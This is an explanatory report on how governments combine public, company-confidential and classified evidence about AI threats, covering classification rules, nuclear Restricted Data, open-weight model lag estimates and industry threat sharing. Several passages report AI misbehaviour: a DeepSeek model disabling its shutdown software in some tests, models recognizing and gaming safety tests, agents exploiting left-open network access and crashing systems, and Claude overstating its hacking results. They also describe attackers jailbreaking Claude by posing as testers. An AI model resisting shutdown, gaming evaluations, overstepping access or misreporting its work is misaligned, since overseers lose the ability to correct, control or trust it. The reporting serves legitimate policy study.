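# How governments combine public, company-held and classified information on AI threats

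## Public, company-held and classified evidence about AI threats

Governments use three kinds of evidence to judge how artificial intelligence might harm their countries. Public signals are anything that anyone can lawfully obtain, such as research papers, released models, benchmark results, company reports, news and satellite images. Company-confidential information is what an AI developer knows but does not publish, such as its misuse logs, internal test results and unreleased models. Classified information is what a government restricts by law to people it has cleared, because disclosure would damage national security. Fusion means combining all three in a single assessment, and the United States has set up the most institutions and processes for doing this.

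The evidence is scattered partly because private companies developed frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The US government had a direct view of many earlier technologies because it helped fund and develop them. The AI companies have no intelligence services, and CSET, a technology-policy research center at Georgetown University, wrote in 2025 that the companies hold critical information about their models' capabilities that officials largely cannot see.

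### One attack seen from three places

In a hypothetical case, a hacking group working for a foreign state opens a dozen accounts on a commercial chatbot and uses the model to plan cyberattacks on electricity companies. Anyone can buy access to the same model, so outside researchers can test how well it finds software flaws and publish the results. If an attack succeeds, a victim or a security firm may publish the malicious code. But this public evidence may not show that the attackers used a chatbot.

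The company can see from the conversations which utilities the users asked about, what code they wanted, what the model gave them and where it refused. It also has payment details and connection records, but a careful group will have faked these. It cannot reliably tell attackers from a utility's own security testers, who ask much the same questions. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) described this difficulty for nuclear topics, where a provider can struggle to tell a legitimate researcher from someone who wants to build a bomb. If the company closes the accounts, the group can move to a rival's model, where the company can no longer see its activity.

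An intelligence agency might have intercepted the group's messages and found out who commands it and which grid operators it plans to attack. But the agency would probably not know what the group typed into the chatbot. Without that, it cannot judge whether the attackers learned something new from the model or only saved a few hours.

Hersman (2026) wrote in *Before the Next Mythos Moment* that companies need government intelligence to ground theoretical risks in real data, and that agencies need quick, suitably sanitized reports of suspicious behavior to spot patterns. Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, was arguing for a new center to do this work. Her case rests on the division of information between companies and government, and she does not document an attack that got through because of it.

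### The bodies that hold or receive the evidence

Seven bodies do much of the work.

- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests AI models.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian government networks and helps the operators of critical infrastructure to defend theirs.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the Pentagon's agency for intercepting foreign communications and protecting the government's most sensitive systems.
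- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is, as Salem (2025), in *NNSA teams up with AI company on tool*, described it, the Energy Department's semi-autonomous agency for maintaining the nuclear weapons stockpile.
- The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is the British government body that tests AI models.
- The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the European Union's rules for general-purpose AI models.
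- The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers, whose members have an agreement to share threat information with one another.

### The threats that governments track

Misuse by people is the threat with the longest history, and the evidence about it varies with the weapon. Hersman observed that cyberattacks are common and fairly predictable, and that defenders already have channels for sharing unclassified information about them. Biological misuse is rare, and no comparable channel existed between government and the AI industry when she wrote. Public evidence about biological misuse can also be misleading. She cited a 2025 benchmark study in which frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists, but noted that the benchmark measures knowledge, not the ability to make a weapon. Most information about who is trying to make one is highly classified.

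Without realistic information about nuclear threats and weak points, an AI developer has trouble working out the paths to harm, designing tests for dangerous capabilities or deciding what score should count as dangerous, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026). It summarizes workshops that the Forum and the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation held in 2025 for AI and nuclear security experts. The experts most feared the theft of material usable in a weapon and sabotage that releases radiation. They expected AI to speed up existing threats more than to create new ones, for example by drawing together scattered public data about a plant's layout, operations and suppliers.

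The Forum is the developers' own body, so it has an interest in finding that developers need more information from government. According to the same summary, however, an attacker's main obstacle is getting the material rather than the knowledge, which weakens the case for that finding and suggests that guarding the plants may do more good than testing the models.

A separate threat is that someone steals a model by copying its weights, the numbers it learned in training. CSET judged in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party could steal the most advanced American models and rapidly adapt them. Developing even the option to secure some weights against a state's hackers could take years, because companies must protect models while huge numbers of untrusted users query them. A rival can also copy part of a model's ability without touching the weights, by training its own model on the original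 model's answers. In either case, the company tends to have the traces of intrusion or odd query patterns, while knowledge of the thief's intentions, if anyone has it, tends to be at an agency.

Governments also watch for sudden gains in what models can do, at home and abroad. Public evidence is especially useful for this, because once a foreign developer sells a model, outsiders can test it and see its price. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* reported that the Chinese company DeepSeek had cut the price of its V4-Pro model to about $0.44 per million input tokens (the chunks of text a model processes), compared with $5.00 for OpenAI's flagship model at the time. This kind of evidence isn't available for unreleased models.

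President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, adds a classified source of evidence on American models. It requires agencies to build a secret benchmark of cyber capability, and the NSA's director decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Agencies are to share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Semafor reported that the White House had discussed an evaluation framework with OpenAI and Anthropic but did not plan to publish its details. Critics objected that secret tests do little for public confidence, while Semafor's columnist suspected that there was not yet much to hide.

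The remaining threat is that an AI agent, a model that takes actions on computers by itself, may act outside its instructions without anyone directing it to. CSET listed loss of control over AI systems among the emergencies for which the Department of Homeland Security should prepare, since trouble that begins with an AI system could spread from one sector to another. Executive Order 14409 deals with agents only as criminals' tools and has no provision for agents that act outside their instructions unprompted. Intelligence agencies are also less able than usual to gather evidence, because there are no plotters whose messages they could intercept. The developer's logs are likely to be the best evidence and may be the only evidence.

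### What makes information classified

President Obama set the general American rules in December 2009 with Executive Order 13526, the White House's *Classified National Security Information*. An official may classify information only if four conditions all hold:

- The official has the authority to classify.
- The information belongs to the government, or the government produced it, had it produced or controls it.
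- The information falls into one of eight listed categories, among them intelligence sources and methods, the vulnerabilities of systems, scientific or technological matters relating to national security, and weapons of mass destruction.
- The official can identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause.

Information is classified as Confidential if its release could cause damage, Secret if the damage could be serious, and Top Secret if it could be exceptionally grave. When in significant doubt, officials must choose the lower level or leave the information unclassified. They may not classify information to hide a violation of law, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition. Basic research not clearly related to national security stays unclassified.

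To see classified information, a person needs a favorable eligibility decision, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a need-to-know. Need-to-know means the executive branch has determined that the person requires the information to carry out or help with an authorized government function. Even with a clearance, a safety engineer at an AI company would have to be helping the government with a specific task.

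The condition about ownership and control matters most for AI. A developer owns its misuse logs and test results, so the order does not cover them while only the developer holds them, however dangerous their contents. If the developer gives copies to an agency, those copies may come under government control, and officials can classify any report the agency writes about them because the government produced it.

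Section 1.7(e) also allows officials to classify a compilation of unclassified items if together they reveal an association or relationship that the items do not reveal separately and that meets the ordinary standards for secrecy. Suppose analysts combine a foreign laboratory's published papers, satellite images of its data center and an American company's record of suspicious queries, all of them unclassified. The conclusion that the laboratory is training a model for military hackers might be Secret. The American company could then be unable to read an assessment based partly on its own data.

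The compilation rule covers only information that the government owns or controls. The order therefore does not apply when a chatbot assembles the same public facts for a private user.

### The exception for nuclear weapons data

Nuclear data fall under a different law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which section 6.2(a) of the 2009 White House order leaves intact. The act governs a category called Restricted Data. The eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, defines the category as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons; the production of special nuclear material, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium; and the use of that material to produce energy. Data the government has removed from the category are excluded. The definition does not depend on who owns or controls the data.

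For that reason lawyers describe such data as "born secret". Zhang and Henderson explain in *AI “Born Secret”?* that the data are classified from the moment someone creates them, whether in a weapons laboratory, at a private company or by an undergraduate. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, anyone who has the data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and passes them on with intent to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. The maximum is ten years if the person only had reason to believe the data would be used for either purpose.

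How this would apply to an AI model is unsettled. Zhang and Henderson reason from a 1979 case in which the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb. Howard Morland had written it from interviews and public material. The government argued that the danger lay in "certain concepts never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another", and the court, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. A model that pieces together a weapon design from public sources would do roughly what Morland did.

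The paper also distinguishes between two ways of releasing a model. If a developer publishes the weights and users can extract nuclear secrets from them, the weights themselves might be born secret. If the developer keeps the weights and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret. All of this is argued by analogy from one ruling, which the paper acknowledges binds no other court.

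The Energy Department's procedure makes the doctrine less automatic than its name suggests. Under the eCFR's *Management of Restricted Data*, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can determine, in writing, that information private persons generated without a government contract is Restricted Data. The department must then publish a notice, but the notice need not reveal any details, according to the rule reprinted in FindLaw's *Can information generated by private entities*.

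Officials are known to have used this power only a few times. The Federation of American Scientists once reported a single instance, then had to correct itself. The director of the Energy Department's classification office recalled at least one more, involving a laser method for separating isotopes, and a former director recalled the power being used on laser fusion work at a private company, KMS Fusion, in the early 1970s. An AI company therefore has little precedent for predicting when officials would use it.

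The same regulations also affect model testing. They bar people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the accuracy of suspected Restricted Data that they find in the open literature, because confirmation can do more damage than the original leak. A developer that informally asks a weapons scientist whether its model's published answer is right should therefore not expect an answer.

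The practical solution has been to test companies' models inside classified government environments. Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership* says that a private company acting alone finds these risks hard to evaluate. From April 2024 the NNSA tested the company's Claude 3 Sonnet, and Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed no frontier model had run in a top secret environment before. The tests also produced material that could be shared outside that environment. According to Axios, the NNSA drew up a list of indicators of worrying conversations, and Anthropic used it to train and test a classifier, a program that sorts chats into harmless and suspect.

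### How company confidentiality differs

A company's "confidential" label is separate from the government's Confidential classification level. Companies protect information through trade-secret law and contracts with employees, customers and partners, and they owe privacy duties to the people whose conversations are in their logs. A company can waive much of this protection without government approval, for example by publishing its own test results. A trade secret can lose its legal protection if a leak makes it public, whereas a leaked classified report remains classified.

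CSET expected companies to resist disclosing advanced capabilities because of competitors, and to hesitate to report harmful incidents because of their reputations. Executive Order 14409 tries to address the commercial concern through contract terms. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to covered models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, under terms that protect confidentiality and intellectual property and restrict use and disclosure.

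Users' privacy is harder to settle in that way. Hersman proposes that companies share suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and evidence of foreign misuse, but not identifiable user logs. That limit would be hard to keep in the hypothetical case of the electricity companies, because an agency would need the account details to match the users with a group it already follows.

### The order of the work

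Governments combine public, company-held and classified information in five steps. First, a government collects public signals, which requires nobody's permission. Second, it receives what companies volunteer, what the law obliges them to report, and what officials learn from tests that companies allow before release. Third, it protects that material from rivals, courts and the press, because companies will otherwise send less of it. Fourth, analysts combine the material with classified intelligence. Fifth, officials return what they can to the companies and to allies, often through a tear line, the part of a classified report written to be detached and shared at a lower classification.

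## What governments can learn from public sources

Governments can draw on seven main types of public information: released model weights, benchmark scores, system cards, research papers, companies' misuse reports, incident databases, and evidence about chips and data centers. They can learn much more from these about what released models can do than about who is misusing them.

### Released weights

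When a developer publishes a model's weights, a government can run the model on its own computers and test it as thoroughly as it likes. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed CAISI to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results, as CAISI explained in its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models. In November 2025 CAISI also tested Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

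For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2, a new model by the Beijing company Z.ai, and ran them on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not watch the tests or change the model during them. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests about hacking, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). Anyone who has the weights can also remove the refusals.

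Governments get this evidence only after a model's release, when it is too late to recall it. CAISI dated its report July 8, 2026, which was 22 days after GLM-5.2 came out. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wants the Commerce Department to publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of a major release, according to a Chinese translation of its report in Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026).

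Tests of released weights can also mislead because some models recognize that they are being tested. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models had gone from almost never recognizing tests to doing so nearly as often as American models within a few months. Fangcun AI, a Beijing safety group, had this problem in October 2026 when it tested a DeepSeek model through the company's public service. According to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026), when the model was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39% of tests. That fell to 2% when the testers told it to allow the shutdown. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to know it was being tested, so neither figure reliably shows how it behaves in ordinary use.

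Governments cannot tell from a model's published weights who is using it. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used across the American economy, but that much of this use was hard to track. A company can download a model and run it privately, and no public count will include that use.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers use to compare models. Scores are one of the fastest public signals because they usually appear on the day a model is released. But the first scores tend to come from the developer, which can choose benchmarks on which its model does well. The training data may also have included the questions, in which case a high score may partly reflect memorization.

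CAISI (2026) compared DeepSeek's own results for V4 Pro, a Chinese model, with results on tests that DeepSeek had not chosen. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, CAISI found that V4 Pro solved 74% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 79%. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI built and keeps private, V4 Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On one public set of mathematics problems, V4 Pro scored 97% and Opus 4.6 scored 92%.

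CAISI is part of a government that wants American companies to lead, so it has a stake in the comparison. Its result is more believable because it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the scores and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published results to rule out errors in its own setup.

### System cards and research papers

A system card is a developer's description of a model's abilities, its risks and the safety tests the developer has run. System cards can cover tests that outsiders would struggle to repeat, but the developer decides what to include. Z.ai published no results of its own for GLM-5.2 on cyber ability, safeguards or resistance to hijacking.

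Many Chinese AI models have no published safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for them in 857 models that nine large Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to Arab 48's *فجوة إفصاح في اختبارات سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالصين* (2026), which cites a Reuters story. It found results for 31 releases, and the companies had published them by launch for only nine. SemiAnalysis did not count general statements that a company trains its models safely. It also warned that a missing result does not prove that nobody ran a test.

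Companies sometimes admit problems in research papers that they would leave out of their marketing. For *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity*, Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, searched Chinese laboratories' technical papers for security incidents. Colville found accounts of agents exploiting network access that their test environments had left open, and in some cases crashing the company's internal systems. No paper described an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming an outside organization. This is weak evidence that no such incident has happened, since Chinese rules require companies to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

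Papers describe finished work, and their authors choose which parts to report. Public sources can also disappear. Z.ai used to publish a list of software flaws that its GLM-5.3 model had found. Colville reported that the company had removed the list and would announce later findings through state databases.

### Misuse reports and incident databases

AI companies publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. These reports are among the few public sources that describe how attackers use chatbots, but the companies choose which cases to publish and when.

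Anthropic's November 2025 report on a spying campaign it calls GTG-1002 is the best-known example. Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers posed as a security firm doing defensive tests, split their attack into innocent-looking tasks and used Claude to carry them out against about 30 organizations. A few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The company spotted the activity in mid-September, about two months before it told the public.

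Anthropic did not name the victims or publish the attackers' prompts. It also left out indicators of compromise, technical traces such as server addresses that help other defenders search their networks for the same intruders. Security researchers, including Kevin Beaumont, criticized this omission. Without the traces, outsiders could not check whether the group was Chinese or whether Claude had done as much of the work as Anthropic claimed. The research page *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* repeats Anthropic's 80 to 90 percent figure but does not independently confirm it.

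Anthropic had good reasons to withhold some of this, since the prompts could have helped other attackers. It also had a commercial interest in the story, because it sells Claude to defenders. But it admitted that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes claimed to have found login details that did not work. Anthropic would probably have left this out if it had written the report purely for publicity. The report is therefore good evidence that the campaign took place, but weaker evidence of how much of it Claude carried out.

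In September 2026 Anthropic reported on biological misuse that it had blocked. Outsiders have even less to check in such cases than after a cyberattack, which can leave traces on the victim's network. A blocked conversation may leave traces only in the company's logs. The public cannot tell from blocked attempts how many users were dangerous, how many were scientists with legitimate questions, or how many attempts the company missed.

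Incident databases collect reports of harm from many companies and countries. Two of the best known are the AI Incident Database, which a nonprofit runs, and the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. Both depend heavily on news coverage. They can help officials notice recurring kinds of harm, but they include only harms that somebody has noticed and made public. Entries may rise because AI is causing more harm or only because more journalists are covering it.

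### Chips and data centers

Governments can find evidence of computing power before a model exists, because satellites can photograph a data center while it is still under construction. Combined with company accounts, power connections and chip sales, these images help analysts estimate how much training a developer could carry out.

Public estimates of training compute are a poor guide to how capable a model will be. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, estimates that Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, which it labels speculative, is about eleven times higher. Yet the two models scored similarly on Epoch's index of overall capability, at 148 and 150, although Kimi K2.5 came out five months later. Epoch gives no estimate of training compute for some newer closed models, such as GPT-5.5.

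The location of the chips can also mislead. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that data centers elsewhere in Asia had been renting computing power to Chinese companies. A count of only the chips inside China would have missed this computing power. After the Commerce Department tightened its rules on such rentals, Reuters reported that Z.ai had delayed releases because it had less access to advanced chips. A photograph of a data center would not have shown who was renting its computing power or that Z.ai had delayed its releases.

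### How far Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier

Officials often want to know how soon anyone will be able to download a model as capable as today's best closed ones. The leading open-weight models in 2026 were mostly Chinese, so estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier overlap with estimates of how far Chinese models trail it. Besides the Epoch and CAISI evaluations, the main public estimates are UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, from July 2026, and an October estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

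| Source and date | What it tested | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, overall ability | 4 months on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, overall ability | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber tasks | About 4 months |
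| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

The estimates differ partly because the organizations use different rules for when a model has caught up. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch took the best open-weight model and looked for the last date on which the best closed model had not been significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, Epoch repeatedly resampled its benchmark data at random and recalculated the results. It counted the open model as having caught up if that model beat the closed one in at least 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model's estimated score to be higher, the average lag grew from four months to six.

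UK AISI and CAISI measure how far open models lag behind closed ones by counting from the release of a closed model with similar scores, which tends to give a longer lag than Epoch's method. Suppose a closed model comes out in January, a clearly better one follows in April, and an open model equal to the January one appears in June. Counting from the January release gives a lag of five months. Epoch's method gives only about two, because it counts from April, when the January model stopped being the best available.

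The estimated gap also depends on the choice of tests. CAISI's figure for DeepSeek V4 Pro would have been about two months, not eight, if CAISI had relied on DeepSeek's own results. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concluded that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also noted that private tests could overstate the gap if testers use outside hosting companies that serve the open models badly.

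CAISI combines its tests with a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the probability of a correct answer is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the ability and difficulty values that best fit all the results, then compares the Chinese model's ability with those of earlier American models. Each subject gets equal weight, so an overall estimate can hide a smaller gap in a dangerous subject. GLM-5.2 matched an American model from December 2025 overall, but matched one from February 2026 on cyber tasks.

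UK AISI found that how far GLM-5.2 lagged behind other models varied even among cyber tests. On 70 short tasks, it did about as well as closed models four months older. On a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI gave the simulation less weight because it had fewer tests of that kind and its simulated networks had no defenders.

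A later joint test shows how much a model's apparent ability can depend on the chosen measure. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) examined another Moonshot AI model in July, around the time of its release. According to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*, Kimi K3 finished a simulated attack and scored 32% on a benchmark of progress toward working exploits, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. But it could not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest comparison models did so in an average of 20.

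The lag also changes over time. UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks through most of 2025, and a shorter one by July 2026. Epoch's measure of the overall lag averaged three months between January 2023 and October 2025, then grew slightly. By late November 2026, Tom's Hardware was reporting that the lag might reach nine months, as Chinese companies lost access to chips and American companies made their models harder to copy.

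Some published figures give the gap as a percentage rather than in months. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A small percentage can still represent months of work. For example, Epoch's four-month lag corresponded to 8 points on its index when the best closed models scored nearly 160, a difference of about 5 percent.

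None of these estimates can show how good unreleased models are. Epoch warned that closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models, which could make the true gap larger. Chinese developers could be doing the same, which would make it smaller. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, told Axios that China may well have very good models in private (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*), but he gave no evidence that such models exist. Governments have to look for that evidence in pre-release tests or intelligence.

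The lag is how long defenders have to prepare before attackers can download a model with today's best capabilities and no safeguards. Defenders would be prudent to plan around the low end of the cyber estimates, about four months, because preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. Even that estimate could prove wrong. UK AISI cautioned that its results do not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

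### The case for an open-source intelligence body

The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American nonprofit, argues that intelligence agencies underuse public evidence. SCSP's *Intelligence in an Age of Data-Driven Competition* cites a long-standing expert estimate that public and commercial sources can supply over 80 percent of the information needed for intelligence, military operations and diplomacy. SCSP blamed hard-to-use software, reduced collection and overzealous security rules for limiting what analysts could get from the government's own open-source material.

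SCSP proposed a dedicated body with professional collectors. Analysts who specialize in a country or subject cannot easily do this work alongside their main jobs, because some foreign websites require a local phone number or an official identity number. Commercial data costs money and may contain information about Americans, which agencies must handle carefully. SCSP wanted the body to employ people both with and without security clearances. It also wanted a public service that would give outside researchers access to some of the material. For AI, staff without clearances could test a downloaded model and discuss the results freely with its developer.

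SCSP offered three designs for a new body: an independent agency, a new member of the intelligence community, or a coordinating office under the Director of National Intelligence. It also described an alternative without a new body, in which the government would set common standards and train existing analysts to use more open sources. A later SCSP report, *Intelligence Innovation* (Usher, Kurata and colleagues, 2024), recommended starting with a public-private partnership while the government worked toward a permanent body.

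Public evidence can mislead because the people who publish it often have reasons to shape it. Z.ai described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private programming test. A rival government could also plant a false paper or exaggerate a success. SCSP expects foreign targets to alter or remove material once they learn that researchers are using it.

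Readers can be selective too. Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that many American claims about China's advantages in AI mistake ambitions for achievements or treat single examples as true of the whole country. A new body could make this worse if it gathered more material without checking it.

These objections are a reason to hire people who can check public evidence, and CAISI's work on DeepSeek shows how useful a check can be. But the objections don't show that a new agency is needed to do this. SCSP's 80 percent figure doesn't show that either, because its sources go back as far as 1969 and it measures how much information is public, not how important that information is. For AI threats, the information that isn't public includes companies' misuse logs and the identities of many attackers.

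### What public evidence can and cannot settle

Public evidence alone can usually settle these questions:

- How well does a released model perform on a given test, and what does it cost to run?
- Which dangerous requests does it refuse, and can users remove the refusals?
- Did the developer publish safety results by the time of release?
- Do the developer's claims hold up on tests that it did not choose?
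- How many months separate two released models on the same tests, under a stated rule?

It cannot settle these without help from companies or intelligence agencies:

- How capable are the models that developers have not released?
- Who ordered an attack, and how much did an AI model contribute to it?
- How many attempts at misuse did a company fail to notice?
- Who is privately running a downloaded model, and for what purpose?
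- What is a developer training in a particular data center?
- Has a company that reports no incidents really had none?

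## Voluntary sharing of threats and vulnerabilities by AI companies

AI companies can answer some questions that public evidence does not. In the United States, they can voluntarily share what they know through three main channels: an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum, CISA's process for reporting AI security problems, and Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse for software flaws. The Trump administration has also promised an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) for AI, through which member companies would exchange warnings. Only the Forum's agreement covers threats such as biological weapons, and there is no settled way to pass information shared under it to the government.

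### What companies share and what they leave out

| What the company has | What it can usefully share | What it normally removes |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious accounts | Patterns of sign-up, payment and questions that link the accounts | Customers' names and contact details |
| Traces of an attack | Server addresses, malicious code, times of activity | Details that would identify a victim |
| Weaknesses in a model | Jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and how often they work | Raw conversations and the design of its filters |
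| Findings about capabilities | The task, the score and how much help the model needed | Training methods, and any steps that would help an attacker |

A useful report includes details, such as a server address, that the recipient can search for in its own records to find the same attacker. A general warning that somebody is asking about power stations is too vague for that. In the earlier hypothetical case of a foreign hacking group using a chatbot to plan attacks on electricity companies, the provider could send its rivals the group's server addresses and favorite prompts without naming the account holders.

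Leaving out the conversations does more harm, because a rival that receives only a summary of a jailbreak cannot try it on its own model. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) therefore asks for the attacker's prompt and the part of the answer that shows the attack worked. A company could often supply these without sharing anyone's private data by repeating the attack from a test account. CISA also asks for whatever is known about the model's architecture and training data, which many developers treat as trade secrets, but it accepts incomplete reports.

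### The Traffic Light Protocol

The sender also has to tell the recipient how far the information may travel. Security teams around the world do this with the Traffic Light Protocol (TLP), a set of labels for unclassified information:

- **TLP:RED** is for the individual recipients only.
- **TLP:AMBER+STRICT** allows recipients to tell colleagues in their own organization who need to know.
- **TLP:AMBER** also allows them to tell their organization's clients who need to know.
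- **TLP:GREEN** allows them to tell others in their professional community, but not the public.
- **TLP:CLEAR** sets no limit.

The labels depend on trust, because someone who ignores an amber label mainly risks receiving no more reports, rather than the prison sentence that may follow from leaking a classified report. A label that is too strict can also keep a warning from the people who need it. If an AI company marks its report on the hacking group TLP:RED, the officials who receive it cannot pass it to the electricity companies without asking the AI company to relax the label.

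### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Forum's members agreed in March 2025 to share information about frontier AI risks with one another. The Forum's executive director, Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, listed six members for a House subcommittee: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* sets out three categories of information that members may share:

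- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that weaken a model's safety or security. Examples are jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorized access to a frontier model or to manipulate it. Members can share who may be behind them and how they work.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, or acting autonomously.

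The hacking group in the hypothetical case targets electricity companies and pays for its access to the model, so its activity falls into the "threat" category only if deceiving a model counts as manipulating it. Any jailbreak the group used would clearly be a vulnerability.

Members compete for customers, so the agreement also restricts what a recipient can do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* lists nine permitted uses, all for safety or security. For example, a company may test its own model with a jailbreak that a rival shared, or generate training examples that teach the model to resist it. The Forum also built legal and technical safeguards to protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

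Most of the evidence that members use the agreement comes from the Forum itself. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found the details of how the agreement was implemented and used unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 said that members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It also said they had used the agreement to develop guidance and test data for prompts that could serve either legitimate or harmful work in biology and cybersecurity. The Forum did not say how many reports members had made or name any attack that the sharing had stopped.

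In May 2026 the Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. Meserole told Congress that many developers already had their own voluntary channels to the government, including to CAISI. An agency could therefore receive one member's account of a campaign without learning what the other five had seen.

### Copying Claude

A dispute over copied models in February 2026 showed how much a single company can miss. Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of training their own models on Claude's answers, a practice AI companies call adversarial distillation. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Meserole cited Anthropic's February 23 accusation along with a Google report and an OpenAI letter to a House committee, both dated February 12.

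Anthropic could count the questions developers sent to Claude, but it could not see what the same developers asked ChatGPT or Gemini. A developer trying to copy several models can divide its questions among their providers, so that each sees what looks like a busy customer. The providers have a better chance of recognizing that the questions belong to one campaign if they compare server addresses, payment details and repeated prompts.

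In *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026), Bloomberg reported on April 6 that the three companies had begun sharing information through the Forum to detect this kind of copying. It cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. The report came six weeks after Anthropic's accusation and more than a year after the Forum's agreement.

The companies do not appear to have published their combined evidence. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether it revealed accounts that each company had missed on its own, or check Anthropic's claim about who was behind the accounts. Anthropic also competes with the developers it accused.

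The case is an encouraging sign for the Forum's agreement, but the companies had an unusually strong reason to cooperate. US authorities estimate that such copying costs American AI laboratories billions of dollars in revenue each year, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. Companies have less to gain financially from warning a rival about a biological threat. Even in this case, the companies were unsure what the law allowed. In June Meserole asked for clearer guidance on what companies may tell one another under antitrust and export control law, and said guidance on distillation would be especially valuable.

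### How a report moves through CISA

CISA published its playbook on January 14, 2025, for organizations that develop, supply or use AI. They can report vulnerabilities in AI systems and security incidents involving them to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with private companies and other governments.

Suppose the AI provider in the electricity case has closed the hacking group's accounts and wants to warn the government. Its report would go through five stages.

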